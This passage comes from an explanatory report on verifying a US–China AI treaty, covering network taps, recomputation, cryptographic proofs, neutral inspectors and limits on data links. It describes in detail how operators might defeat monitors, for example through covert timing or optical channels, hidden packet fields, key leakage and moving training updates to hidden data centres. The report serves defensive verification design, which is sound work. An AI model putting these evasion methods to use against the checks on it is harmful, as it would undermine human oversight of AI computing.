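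A blind trial could test the disagreement. A factory would make several hundred guarantee processors from a published design, and a well-funded red team would secretly alter some of them. American and Chinese specialists would then separately try to identify the altered ones. The unaltered chips would reveal false accusations. If the specialists caught all of 59 different alterations, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 95% of the alterations that this red team might make. The organisers could begin with a very simple processor and repeat the trial with more complex ones until the specialists failed.

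If they failed even with a processor too simple to monitor AI chips, that would strongly support Cankaya. Success with a processor that could monitor them would answer his main objection, though it would not rule out methods known only to an intelligence agency. The enclosure would need a separate test, in which specialists tried to open it without leaving a trace.

Nobody appears to have published such a trial, or results from a complete flexHEG. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, a prototype could measure a chip's power use in fine detail, but it was far from the full design. Amodo and Lucid have since built two pilot systems, but neither contains a processor that rival states designed together. Researchers could start from OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source designs for security chips that already provide some of the functions a guarantee processor needs. Either could be used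 for a first blind trial without exposing a secret AI chip or model.

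## Could each side rely on its own devices and cross-check the rest?

If nobody can show that a shared processor contains nothing hidden, each of the two governments could instead build the devices it relies on, install them next to the other's and compare the results. Cankaya's working draft describes such a system, in which the two sides share only optical parts and enclosures that both can inspect.

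Nobody appears to have built the complete system or let a red team attack it, although companies already sell many of the components and Amodo's pilot rack combines network taps with recomputation. The latest draft of the design appears to be version 0.2, dated 23 June 2026, which Cankaya published partly to find out where other researchers disagree with him.

### What would the two sides share?

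Large data centres send much of their data as pulses of light through glass fibres, and a *splitter* can copy that data. In the simplest kind, the manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two fibres, so light entering one leaves through both. A splitter has no memory, program or power supply. Specialists can examine it under a microscope, and a side that still has doubts can install a spare and take the original to a laboratory.

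Splitters give both sides the same data without either relying on the other. If an American device copied the data for the Chinese side instead, the Chinese would have to trust that the copy was accurate.

In the draft, each side trusts a chip only if that side manufactured and assembled it at home. Inspection by the side's own specialists is not enough. This strict rule applies only to the small devices that fingerprint, compare and release data. The AI chips can come from any manufacturer, because neither side has to trust them.

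### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Chinese company runs an approved model in Guizhou, the United States is the inspecting side, and a customer in Shanghai sends the model a question. The model runs on a *pod*, a closed group of servers with a few hundred AI chips. Data can enter or leave the pod only through a monitored fibre.

1. The question arrives through the fibre and the answer leaves the same way. A splitter sends a copy of all the traffic to a tap that the Americans built.
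2. The tap calculates a fingerprint for each batch of data. It has only fixed circuits that never interpret the content, so it can't tell where a question begins or ends.
3. The fingerprints leave the tap through another fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy, and the operator recalculates the fingerprints from its own record of the traffic. If the two sets match, the tap has added no other data.
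4. The fingerprints leave the site and reach the Americans. The operator keeps the full traffic, along with a *manifest* that lists what each group of fingerprints covers, such as one answer or one file download.
5. Some time later, the Americans choose fingerprints at random, including those for this answer. Their choice travels through a one-way link into a secure evaluation environment in the same data centre.
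6. The operator delivers the matching records and the details needed to repeat the work. Each side's computer checks the records against the fingerprints and puts the question and answer back together.
7. Each side's computer has the model answer the question again and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It also checks whether the model is on the approved list and, if the agreement restricts uses, whether this use was allowed.
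8. The computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, the result leaves through a splitter, so both governments receive the same message. It normally lists only the fingerprints that passed. After a violation it could identify the suspicious fingerprints without revealing the data.

If the operator can't produce a record that matches its fingerprint, the operator has failed the check outright. If the new answer differs from the recorded one, someone has to investigate whether the operator may have lied about the model or a technical fault could be to blame. If the two sides' computers produce different results, no result leaves the environment and someone has to investigate the difference.

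### How can a side check a device it doesn't trust?

The tap and the American evaluation computer pose the greatest risk to the Chinese operator because both handle its secrets. Cankaya considers this risk a dealbreaker unless the operator can confirm exactly what enters and leaves both devices.

The operator can do this only if each output has a single correct form. A batch of traffic has one fingerprint, so the operator can recognise anything else as wrong. If the tap sent a written summary instead, many wordings would be correct, and the choice among them could carry a secret. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya therefore suggests that taps only collect evidence, using circuits simple enough to inspect, and that separate computers do the complicated checks.

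The tap could still hide a message in correct fingerprints by changing its laser's colour very slightly or pausing a little longer before some fingerprints than others. To prevent this, the fingerprints pass through a forwarding station that the Chinese control. The station converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same data on with its own laser, in batches or after random delays, which removes anything hidden in the original light. The Americans also need to know that the station hasn't dropped or altered fingerprints, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the tap, which compares the copy with what it sent.

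The Americans' choice of records travels into the evaluation environment through a *one-way link*, also known as a data diode. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser. A component between them blocks light travelling backwards, and the operator can add splitters to check whether any gets through.

The operator could also hide messages in ordinary traffic, using packet header fields that hardly affect delivery or the length of the gaps between packets. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya writes that the monitoring device must fingerprint all the traffic and erase any signals that nobody could check later. Security researchers call a device that erases such signals an *active warden*. Researchers at Rice University built a fast one with a programmable switch. Cankaya would prefer fixed circuits but knows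 of no warden built that way.

Some packets also need random numbers, and a number chosen by one side could hide a message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose electronic coin flips to generate these numbers. In a typical version, each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the equipment combines them. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

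Cankaya recommends that the evaluation environment contain at least three small groups of computers: one trusted by the inspected side, one by the inspecting side, and one by a third party. Splitters send every group the same records, and nothing leaves the environment unless the groups' results agree. If the United States were inspecting China and the American computers output part of the Chinese model, the other groups' output would not match. If the Chinese computers reported "compliant" after a violation, the American result would differ.

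This protection depends on the computers not sharing weaknesses, so they need different hardware and software from separate suppliers. If all three used the same open-source program to read the records, a flaw in it could let one specially prepared file mislead them all into agreeing on the wrong result.

| Component | Who builds it | Who must trust it | What the other side can check | If the maker is dishonest |
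|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitters and one-way links | Either side | Both sides | Both can examine the parts and take samples to a laboratory | A device might miss some traffic, or signals might travel the wrong way, until an inspection finds the altered part |
| Network tap | Inspecting side | Inspecting side | The inspected side recalculates every fingerprint | The tap could try to send out secrets, but the output would no longer match |
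| Forwarding station | Inspected side | Inspected side | The inspecting side gets a copy of what the station sends | The station could drop or alter fingerprints, but the copy would show this |
| Evaluation computers | Each side and a third party | Each trusts its own | The results must agree before anything leaves | One computer could block a result but not forge one |
| AI chips that repeat the work | Any manufacturer | Nobody | Each side's own small computer compares the answer with the record | A wrong answer would not match |
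| Radio and sound sensors | Inspecting side | Inspecting side | The inspected side can test them, and they send out only an alarm | They could raise false alarms |

In a data centre in Virginia, the roles would be reversed, and a Chinese tap would receive a copy of American customers' traffic. American security officials would have to accept that the splitters and the forwarding station prevented the tap from passing anything on. They might still object to a foreign device receiving unencrypted traffic. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a verification workshop that found taps might conflict with strict requirements to encrypt data on internal networks.

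A competing design, described in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, avoids this problem. The traffic is already encrypted when it passes through the inspecting side's device, which records commitments to it. The operator later has to show that a permitted computation would have predicted a randomly chosen output well. The recomputation doesn't have to match exactly, but the better it predicts the output, the less room there is for the results of undeclared work. As a rough illustration, if it gives the recorded word a 50% probability, that word could carry one bit of hidden information, whereas at 99% it could carry only about 0.015 bits.

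### Why does the system still need guards and cameras?

All of this assumes that the operator has no other way to communicate with the pod. The operator could run a second fibre under the floor, hide a radio in a server or send signals along the power cables, and the tap's fingerprints would still look correct.

Cankaya's draft therefore calls for constant monitoring of the building's perimeter, the cables to the taps, and everyone who enters, including which devices they touch. Sensors listen for suspicious radio signals and sounds from the servers. Inspectors also examine random samples of the optical parts, the sensors and any seals, and check who made each device. They have to make sure that nobody has replaced an American tap with a Chinese copy, but they don't have to establish that a chip is free of hidden functions.

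The inspectors are a risk to the operator, because a foreign intelligence service could recruit one. Cankaya suggests the operator could require teams of people from different backgrounds who watch one another.

Signals that escape through walls and cables are hard to eliminate, so he proposes making hidden channels very slow, using filters on power lines and equipment that drowns out radio signals. The acceptable speed depends on the location. At 1,000 bits a second, an operator would need about 250 years to smuggle a one-terabyte model out of the pod, but the American computer in the evaluation environment could leak a 256-bit encryption key in about a quarter of a second. The evaluation environment therefore needs much stricter protection, but it may fill only three racks, which guards can watch more closely than a whole data centre.

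The draft does not specify how many such environments there should be. If each data centre has its own, no secret has to leave the building, but there are more places where something could leak. Sharing one among several data centres leaves fewer places to guard, but the operators have to send their records across the country.

A tap also can't reveal work whose results stay inside the pod. Cankaya suggests an optional check that would fill the pod's memory with random data and demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a strict time limit. If the operator had kept a hidden model in some of that memory, the servers would lack some of the random data. Fetching it from another server would take one or two microseconds, compared with about a tenth of a microsecond from the server's own memory. Filling a pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours.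 When he wrote the draft, he knew of no demonstration that a device on the network could tell one server's memory from another's by timing like this.

### Whose hardware should repeat the work?

Ideally, the second run gives exactly the same answer as the first. Otherwise an operator could hide messages in the differences, and the two sides' computers might give different results even when the operator is honest. Exact matches are difficult because computers round their results, so the order of a calculation can change the answer. A typical computer gets 0.6000000000000001 if it adds 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3, but 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1. An AI chip does such arithmetic billions of times for each answer, and a tiny difference can change a word.

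*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) showed that software can predict and reproduce these rounding decisions, so a different type of processor can repeat the work. The operator has to record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the work among the chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests keeps changing. The demonstration used Nvidia's software and a small model with four billion parameters. Researchers would need to show the same for larger models and for Huawei's chips before the method could treat both countries equally.

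The inspecting side learns most if its own hardware repeats the work. Its computer has the weights, the code and the customer's question, so it can determine which program ran and look for forbidden uses. But a single leak could reveal the operator's most valuable secrets, and the algorithms that make a model efficient may be short enough to leak quickly.

If the inspected side's hardware repeats the work, those secrets never enter a foreign computer. But the inspecting side then has to worry that the hardware simply returns the expected answer.

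Cankaya proposes a compromise in which a small computer that the inspecting side trusts holds the recorded answer and sends only the question, the weights and the other inputs to powerful AI chips that nobody trusts. The chips don't receive the recorded answer, so they can't copy it, and a false answer is very unlikely to match. The inspecting side can therefore use ordinary AI chips without trusting their manufacturer, but it would have to make sure that the operator had not hidden the expected answer in the inputs. The compromise also doesn't protect the operator from leaks, because the inspecting side's small computer still handles the records.

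*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a check that reveals less. Answering requests involves many small, separate jobs, while training has to carry its progress from one step to the next. A million words of text takes up a few megabytes, but the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about a terabyte at one byte each. If the operator can reproduce every sampled output from small amounts of new data and computing, the chips are unlikely to be training a large model. The paper argues that a data centre could not pass such a check while training a frontier model, even with algorithms designed to evade it.

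The inspecting side wouldn't need to read the program or the customer's question, so the operator's own hardware could do much of the checking. But the check wouldn't show whether someone had used the model to plan a cyberattack. Under an agreement that bans only large training runs, the Chinese operator could reasonably refuse to put its weights in an American computer. If the agreement also bans particular uses, something has to examine the content, and the operator has to accept more risk.

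### What would cryptographic proofs add?

Cankaya's backup plan replaces the evaluation environment with zero-knowledge proofs. The operator would prove that the approved model produced the recorded answer from the recorded question, without revealing the weights. The Americans could check the proof on a computer in their own country. No American device would need to handle the full records, so the operator would no longer have to protect the place where a leak would do most harm.

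Generating a proof takes far more computing than the original work, but the operator would need proofs only for the sampled requests. Most current methods also require the operator to reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, but not its weights.

A more basic problem is that the proofs use whole numbers while AI chips use rounded decimals, so the operator proves a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which applies sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion parameters, notes that a proof about a standard version of the calculation is not evidence that the original run took place. The Americans would still need taps to tie the proof to the actual traffic, and guards to protect the taps.

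Designers can also make mistakes in the proof system itself. *Seal, Then Sample* distinguishes between accepting an honest operator's records, which ordinary tests can show, and rejecting a dishonest operator's false records. A treaty needs the second property, and a red team would have to spend most of its time testing it.

Cryptography could also help when the evaluation computers disagree. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, 2026) presents a method for identifying which of two competing servers gave the correct output. Such methods usually compare the servers' results halfway through the calculation, then halfway through the part where they first differ, and so on until they find the first step on which the servers disagree. For a calculation with a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. A much simpler device, or even a person with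 a calculator, might then be able to check that step. This wouldn't reveal whether the faulty server had broken down or its maker had tampered with it, but the two governments would know whose server to examine.

### Objections to the draft

Two readers doubted that the system could avoid large numbers of false alarms. Cankaya relies on AI programs to read the sampled records and detect forbidden uses. Suppose such a program wrongly flags one permitted answer in a thousand, and one answer in a thousand really does break the rules. Among 3,000 sampled answers, it would flag about three permitted ones and at most about three forbidden ones. A cheater's violations could pass as false alarms, so it wouldn't need to keep them out of the sample. One of the readers pointed out that better rules for handling alarms can't fix this, because the error rate comes from the AI program.

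Cankaya doesn't appear to have replied to this objection. The draft says that testing must identify the usual false alarms and their causes, and it lists how accurate the AI judges are as an open question. The objection is a good reason to begin with rules that need no AI judgement, such as a list of approved models.

A reader also argued that exact recomputation would force operators to freeze all their software, because a single unpredictable component would keep the results from matching. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek designed the inference code for its V4 model to do so. The reader accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it, so repeating a random piece would take inspectors a lot of computation. Cankaya suggests checking inference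 first, and examining finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

Another reader asked whether the design would forbid companies from training one model across several data centres. The links between the sites carry enormous amounts of data and run through places that are hard to guard. Cankaya called this a tricky case but expects that very large data centres will make such training unnecessary. If they don't, he would treat each site as a separate unit and check randomly chosen links between them, so that the operator couldn't predict which ones. Harack and colleagues plan for training spread over many small sites, and if they are right, monitoring these links would be a central part of the system. Cankaya also conceded that the design can't find undeclared data centres, which he considers mainly a political problem.

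He raises the issue of secure installation himself. The draft starts with a system that is already in place and working, and doesn't explain how to install the taps safely, bring each side's computers into the evaluation environment, or power them. These omissions are serious because a technician could leave one fibre untapped, and a power cable can carry hidden signals. The nuclear researchers' method of choosing at random among identical copies would help both sides select the devices, but not verify the wiring. To verify it, specialists from both sides would probably have to trace every cable together and then keep the area under observation.

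The design also needs builders in both countries. The roughly 40 people at the workshop Cankaya describes largely agreed on a basic version, with monitoring devices that technicians can add to existing data centres and a separate set of computers that can send out only a limited amount of data. They also concluded that mainland China had almost no researchers working on AI verification for treaties. The later paper by Shih, Song and colleagues shows that some Chinese researchers are interested in verification, but China would still need a tap of its own. If it had to use one designed by Americans, it would lose the main benefit of the arrangement.

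A tap would be a good first device for both countries, because its job is simple and its output has only one correct form. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. An American and a Chinese team could each build one from separately bought parts, following the same published specification, and connect both to a fibre carrying invented traffic. The two taps should produce identical fingerprints. The teams could then swap devices and try to make the other's tap leak a secret or miss a packet.

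## What can a neutral country or international body add?

In Cankaya's design, a third party supplies one of the three groups of computers in the evaluation environment. A neutral country or an international organisation could do much more by making the monitoring equipment, hosting and running it, or judging the results. A maker would have to be free of secret influence, and a host would have to withstand pressure from both sides. A judge would need experts capable of reaching a finding, and would have to be willing to announce one that a great power dislikes.

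Rival states have sometimes inspected each other without a neutral third party. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

### Who has inspected whom?

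Between two states, that was the usual arrangement. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers 99 compliance mechanisms, or provisions for checking, in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the states inspected each other in 95% of cases. In multilateral ones, an institution did the inspecting in 47.4% of cases. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same data, though they count 31 agreements. Their percentages correspond to these numbers:

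| Who inspects | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| The states themselves | 58 | 20 |
| An institution | 3 | 18 |

Institutions were about ten times as common in multilateral treaties, but even there the states inspected each other slightly more often.

Part of the reason is the number of pairs of states. Two states make one pair, but the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention could form more than 18,000, and nobody could organise that many mutual inspections. An agreement between the United States and China alone would belong in the first column, where mutual inspection has ample precedent, but one that also bound Europe, India and the Gulf states would belong in the second.

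These figures don't show which choice works better, because they record who inspected but not whether the other parties believed the findings or who made the instruments. They also don't represent 99 independent decisions, since Washington and Moscow negotiated many of the bilateral treaties and could reuse provisions they already knew.

Both teams did their work at a two-day research event in April 2026, and they made different recommendations based on the same data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate because they expect bilateral exchanges to be insufficient. Chennery and colleagues would prioritize bilateral arrangements in the near term while laying the groundwork for an international body.

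### How do existing bodies make their results believable?

The IAEA has reported collecting data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors. According to its *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011), member states' support programmes help to develop such equipment, while the agency defines what it needs, tests the results and authorises it for routine inspections.

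*Cybersecurity for Safeguards*, by Haddal, DeLand and colleagues, explains that before the IAEA authorises an instrument, independent specialists check it for security weaknesses. They work through the support programme of a different member state from the one developing the instrument. Prototypes are tested at operators' facilities, and systems that will run unattended typically undergo 90 days of tests at the agency's headquarters. The process can take several years, which would be a serious drawback for AI. Later modifications can introduce new weaknesses, so Haddal and colleagues recommend another review before a modified version is used.

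The agency is even stricter about equipment it shares with a nuclear plant's operator. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, describe an additional vulnerability analysis of the system as the partners will use it. The analysts assume an opponent with a state's resources, who knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys and can make exact counterfeits of its enclosures. The equipment stays under seal, and the agency approves and installs every software update. Partners often ask why the agency doesn't trust them, and Tolk and Zendel answer that, in many cases, the trust partners want would let them alter the equipment or the data.

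So the IAEA doesn't ask anyone to trust an instrument just because an international organisation owns it. But its rule on reviewers would need strengthening for the United States and China. If an American laboratory developed a network tap and a Canadian one reviewed it, two member states would have taken part, but Beijing would have little reason to be satisfied. Each government would want to choose who reviews equipment from its rival.

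The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) guards against error or dishonesty at any one laboratory by having at least two designated laboratories analyse each sample that inspectors send away, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex requires. The annex also lets the inspected state keep a portion of the sample. Laboratories must pass regular proficiency tests to keep their designation.

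This didn't prevent a dispute in 2018, after a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found signs of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW's director-general replied that his staff had put a precursor of BZ in a control sample to test the laboratories' work. The control sample was good scientific practice, but it also gave Russia something to cite against the findings. An AI inspectorate that planted fake violations to test its analysts would need to record them beforehand, perhaps with a commitment, so that it could later prove which ones it had planted.

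An AI record would in one way be easier to share among laboratories than a soil sample from an inspected site, because every copy is exact. But each copy of a model's weights gives someone another chance to steal them, and a soil sample is rarely as valuable.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, states own and operate the monitoring stations they host. The stations measure tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles, and send their data to a centre in Vienna. The centre makes both the raw data and its own analysis available to all members, so a government that distrusts the analysis can do its own. The treaty leaves the final judgement about any suspicious event to the members. It has not entered into force, but most of the planned network of 337 facilities already works.

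The IAEA generally does not share detailed data from its instruments. One reason is that an operator who knows an instrument's errors can exploit them. For example, if an operator knows that a scale is accurate only to within 1%, they could remove 0.5% of the material from each container, declare the full weight, and expect the difference to pass as measurement error.

The two policies suit different kinds of data. Earthquakes are not secret, but a measurement inside a nuclear plant can help someone cheat or expose an industrial process. AI verification would produce both kinds of data. The parties could share the commitments with every member but would have to guard the records themselves much more closely.

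### Is a neutral maker safer?

For decades Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, whose governments used them for diplomatic and military messages. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the American CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies had the encryption in many of the machines weakened so that they could read the messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept control until 2018.

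Swiss neutrality was part of the machines' appeal, but customers could not tell from it who owned the company or who had designed the encryption. They also could not count on the Swiss government to warn them. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that the country's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company.

The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, because they suspected the company of having ties to the West. China would therefore have particular reason to distrust an AI monitor from a Swiss firm. American officials, who know how well the operation worked, would have to consider whether China had done something similar with another neutral company.

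Crypto AG's customers had mostly bought finished machines from a supplier they trusted. If both governments could examine an AI monitor's design, choose units at random and take some apart, a dishonest maker would find it harder to cheat. But they would need the same checks for a monitor made by a rival, so a neutral maker would save them little work. A small country might also have to buy its chips from American or Chinese suppliers.

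Using several independent suppliers gives better protection against a false result, provided the parties combine the results in the right way. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a neutral maker secretly works for China. If its monitor is the only one in a Chinese data centre, there is a one in ten chance that China can forge a "compliant" result. If American and Chinese monitors are added and all three must report "compliant" for the result to count, China also has to defeat the American monitor. If two out of three are enough, the risk returns to one in ten, because China could forge the result using only the Chinese and neutral monitors.

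Harack and colleagues raise the possibility of using three monitoring systems, one each from the inspected side, the inspecting side and a credible third party. All three would make commitments to the same traffic and automatically alert everyone to a mismatch. The neutral system is useful when the other two disagree, because its result suggests which one to examine first.

Extra suppliers increase the inspected operator's risk of being spied on. If each foreign device had a 10% chance of containing a hidden transmitter, there would be a 19% chance that at least one of two devices from unrelated makers contained one. The operator would also have to study two foreign designs instead of one.

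### A neutral data centre

Harack and colleagues propose that rivals carry out their most sensitive checks in a neutral data centre. A third country or an international institution would control it, and both sides would verify and monitor it. They think the best location is probably a country not strongly aligned with either side, because each government would fear for its secrets if the data centre were on the other's territory.

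Suppose China wants to test an American company's model with secret questions. In a centre without a connection to the outside world, the check could work as follows:

1. The American company encrypts the model and sends it on a disk. The key travels separately, in a form that only one particular machine in the centre can use.
2. The Chinese send their test questions in the same way.
3. The machine checks that the model matches a commitment from the data centre where the company normally runs it.
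4. It then runs a test program that both sides have read.
5. Only the result leaves the centre, and both governments receive it.

For a simple yes or no, Harack and colleagues even mention raising a flag that observers could see from far outside the building.

In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. The host country could still seize the building by force, as it could an embassy, so each side might reserve the right to erase or destroy every data-storing device inside. A government that expected to fail a check could misuse this right to prevent a result. The parties could therefore agree in advance to repeat any interrupted check at another site and to treat a refusal as a failure. A repeat would be possible because the company would still have the model and the inspecting side would still have the commitment. Harack and colleagues also suggest several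 centres in different countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close the only one.

A trustworthy host can control who enters the centre and still not know what is inside the chips. One of the two governments would distrust the supplier whether the centre used Nvidia's servers or Huawei's. Servers from the United States might also come with export conditions, such as the tracking software that Nvidia now requires some foreign cloud companies to use.

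Both sides would therefore have to examine the machines themselves. Harack and colleagues expect intensive inspections when data centre hardware is first installed. Inspectors would return when staff replaced equipment, when one side suspected a violation, and at random. The neutral location would help protect the building, but inspectors could still miss an altered chip, so the centre would be safer if it also checked its results by comparing those from Cankaya's three groups of computers.

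In a more ambitious version, the rivals would move some of their ordinary AI work to neutral centres. They could then check the work on adjacent machines, without sending the model elsewhere. A government that left the agreement might lose the chips it had placed abroad, which would give it a reason to stay. Harack and colleagues suggest that the parties could expand the arrangement gradually and in step. Neither government is likely to begin with its most important chips, because the host or the rival could hold them hostage.

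Harack and colleagues believe that construction of the centre could start almost immediately, but they know of no public solution to its security problems that would withstand a determined state. They say that AI verification depends heavily on whether the centre is feasible.

One option in *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, is for the parties to jointly build and physically secure data centres. Harack, Trager, Baker and Scher all took part in the expert discussion behind the brief, so it is not independent support for the idea. The board's scientists also speak for themselves, not for the United Nations.

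Finding a host would be difficult too. The OPCW has its headquarters and laboratory in the Netherlands, a member of NATO, so a country doesn't have to be neutral in every dispute to host an inspection body. But the Dutch government restricts exports of chipmaking machines to China, so Beijing would probably consider the Netherlands too involved in the rivalry over AI to host an AI inspection body. The governments that have joined Washington's declaration on AI supply chains could face the same objection.

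### Who would judge?

Neutrality probably helps most after the equipment has produced a result. If an American commission accuses China of cheating, Beijing can call the accusation political. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that this is harder when the finding comes from a neutral secretariat. In the Uppsala data, institutions carried out nine of the 13 challenge inspections, in which one state suspects another, but were responsible for only 21% of all mechanisms. The difference is suggestive, but there are only 13 cases, and the pattern may again reflect the number of parties.

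Someone also has to start the inquiry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states tend not to request formal challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspected violator. In an AI agreement, the suspect might be the great power itself. The researchers propose that anomalies in computing use trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation. The parties would have to set the threshold carefully, or false alarms would keep sending inspectors to innocent operators.

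How much a neutral official adds depends on the rule. When a computer checks models against an approved list, the official does little more than witness the result. A ban on dangerous capabilities needs much more judgement because AI chips, unlike sarin, have civilian uses, and the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. For disputes that no automated test can settle, Harack and colleagues consider letting a human assessor examine the secret material, though only in extreme cases. The assessor might then have to live apart from most of society for a time.

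The UN board describes a more modest job in which an international body could receive notice before a company trains a highly capable model. Cloud providers would confirm that the company had given notice before letting it use large numbers of chips. The board also thinks verification built into hardware is particularly attractive when the parties can't find a third party they all trust. But the experts it consulted disagreed about whether such hardware could work between rival states. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

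An international judge would also struggle to hire qualified staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, so it loses experienced staff. Many qualified candidates would come from American or Chinese AI companies and might hope to return to them, so the parties would need rules on which cases these inspectors could judge and how soon they could go back.

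## How should the strengths and limits of a tool be measured?

How much a "compliant" result proves depends on what the tool's testers assumed. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates how much hidden computing an operator could run in a data centre without the electricity readings revealing it. If the inspecting side has only a power meter and knows the number format of the declared calculations, the upper limit is 1.16 on the paper's scale. With all the further checks and assumptions that the paper considers, the limit falls to 0.059, about a twentieth of that, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either number for the same meter.

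An assessment should therefore cover eight points, precisely enough for both governments to test each one. The figures in this table are invented.

| Point | Too vague | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Claim checked | "Responsible use" | "These 10,000 listed chips trained no model above an agreed size in March" |
| Assumed adversary | "A malicious operator" | "A government that controls the building and staff, can practise on replicas, and wants to avoid exposure" |
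| What each side must trust | "Secure hardware" | A list of every part, program and person that could make the result false or leak a secret |
| Detection rate | "Highly accurate" | "Caught 57 of 60 forbidden runs, each on at least 1% of the chips" |
| False alarms | "Very few" | "Two in 90 days of ordinary work" |
| Information leaked | "Preserves privacy" | "One pass or fail a week, and at most 1,000 hidden bits a second" |
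| Cost | "Affordable" | "0.5% of the servers' price, 2% of their speed, and four guards per shift" |
| When the result expires | Nothing | "Valid for this chip and software version, if there are no unlisted disks" |

The assessors should also say whether each number was measured, scaled up from a smaller measurement, calculated from a model, or estimated from other people's work. These are very different kinds of evidence, and secondhand accounts often don't distinguish between them.

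### Making the claim exact

Suppose an operator claims that "these computers only run finished models and train no new ones". The parties first have to decide what counts as finished, because developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little more for a particular purpose.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case. A model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful behaviour more likely. As *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out, much of this work is ordinary inference. A developer could generate the attempts in monitored data centres, using 95% of its computing power, and calculate the changes to the weights in hidden ones with the other 5%. The essay says that existing verification proposals would create some hurdles for this scheme, but that training might continue about as efficiently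 as before.

The monitored computers would then only run models, so the operator's claim could be literally true even while those computers did most of the work of training a new model. A better claim would also cover what enters the data centre. For example, the operator might have to register the fingerprint of every model it runs and load at most one new version a month. Reinforcement learning needs frequent updates, so a monthly limit would slow it considerably.

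Baker and colleagues distinguish whether a technical rule achieves its political purpose from whether anyone can verify compliance with it. Assessors of a tool can answer only the second question, but they should at least point out a loophole this large.

### Limits on data links

Chips training a model together constantly exchange corrections to its weights, while chips answering requests mostly need to receive questions and send answers. An inspecting side could therefore restrict the links between groups of chips so that answers get through but training becomes very slow.

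Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes such a system. The operator divides the data centre into pods, each just large enough to run the biggest permitted model. In the main example, a pod is a rack of 72 chips, the permitted model has 6 trillion parameters, and the link carries at most 125 megabytes a second in each direction. A router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod, which makes it hard to split a calculation across a chain of pods, each passing its result to the next.

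According to the analysis, a busy pod that received many images would need at most about 60 megabytes a second, so an honest operator should hardly notice a limit of 125 megabytes a second. But training a model of 60 trillion parameters with one common method would require every pod to take in about 120 terabytes at each step. At the limit, this would take 11 days, while the computing for the step takes about nine seconds.

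Even allowing for other methods that exchange far less data, Lucid Computing estimates that training the 60-trillion-parameter model would take at least 350 times as long, or 350 times as many chips. That would mean diverting computing power worth roughly $50 billion to $100 billion.

Nobody has measured this slowdown. An AI system produced the analysis from published specifications and research, and at the time of the proposal nobody had built or attacked the system. The estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions:

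- If the links carried ten times as much data, the slowdown would be a tenth as large.
- If the operator could choose which pods share a router, the slowdown might be as little as 25 times. Lucid therefore wants auditors to control the assignment and change it at random.
- If the new model were only twice the permitted size, instead of ten times, the random routing would hinder training much less.

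The estimate doesn't cover fine-tuning, reinforcement learning within a pod, or any training of a model small enough to fit in one. So link limits could support the claim that nobody here is training a much larger model, but not that no training is happening. The limits would also require developers to move web searches and other tools out of the pods, which Lucid considers the most burdensome part of its proposal.

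### Memory wiping

A training run has to carry its progress from one step to the next. If the operator regularly erases all the memory in a pod, any progress that hasn't left through the monitored link is lost. To prove that everything is gone, the operator can use a version of Cankaya's memory check in which the server calculates the filling data itself instead of receiving it:

1. The inspecting side sends a short random number.
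2. The operator's server uses it to calculate a very long series of numbers, each of which depends on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The inspecting side asks for the numbers at randomly chosen locations and allows only a moment for each reply.

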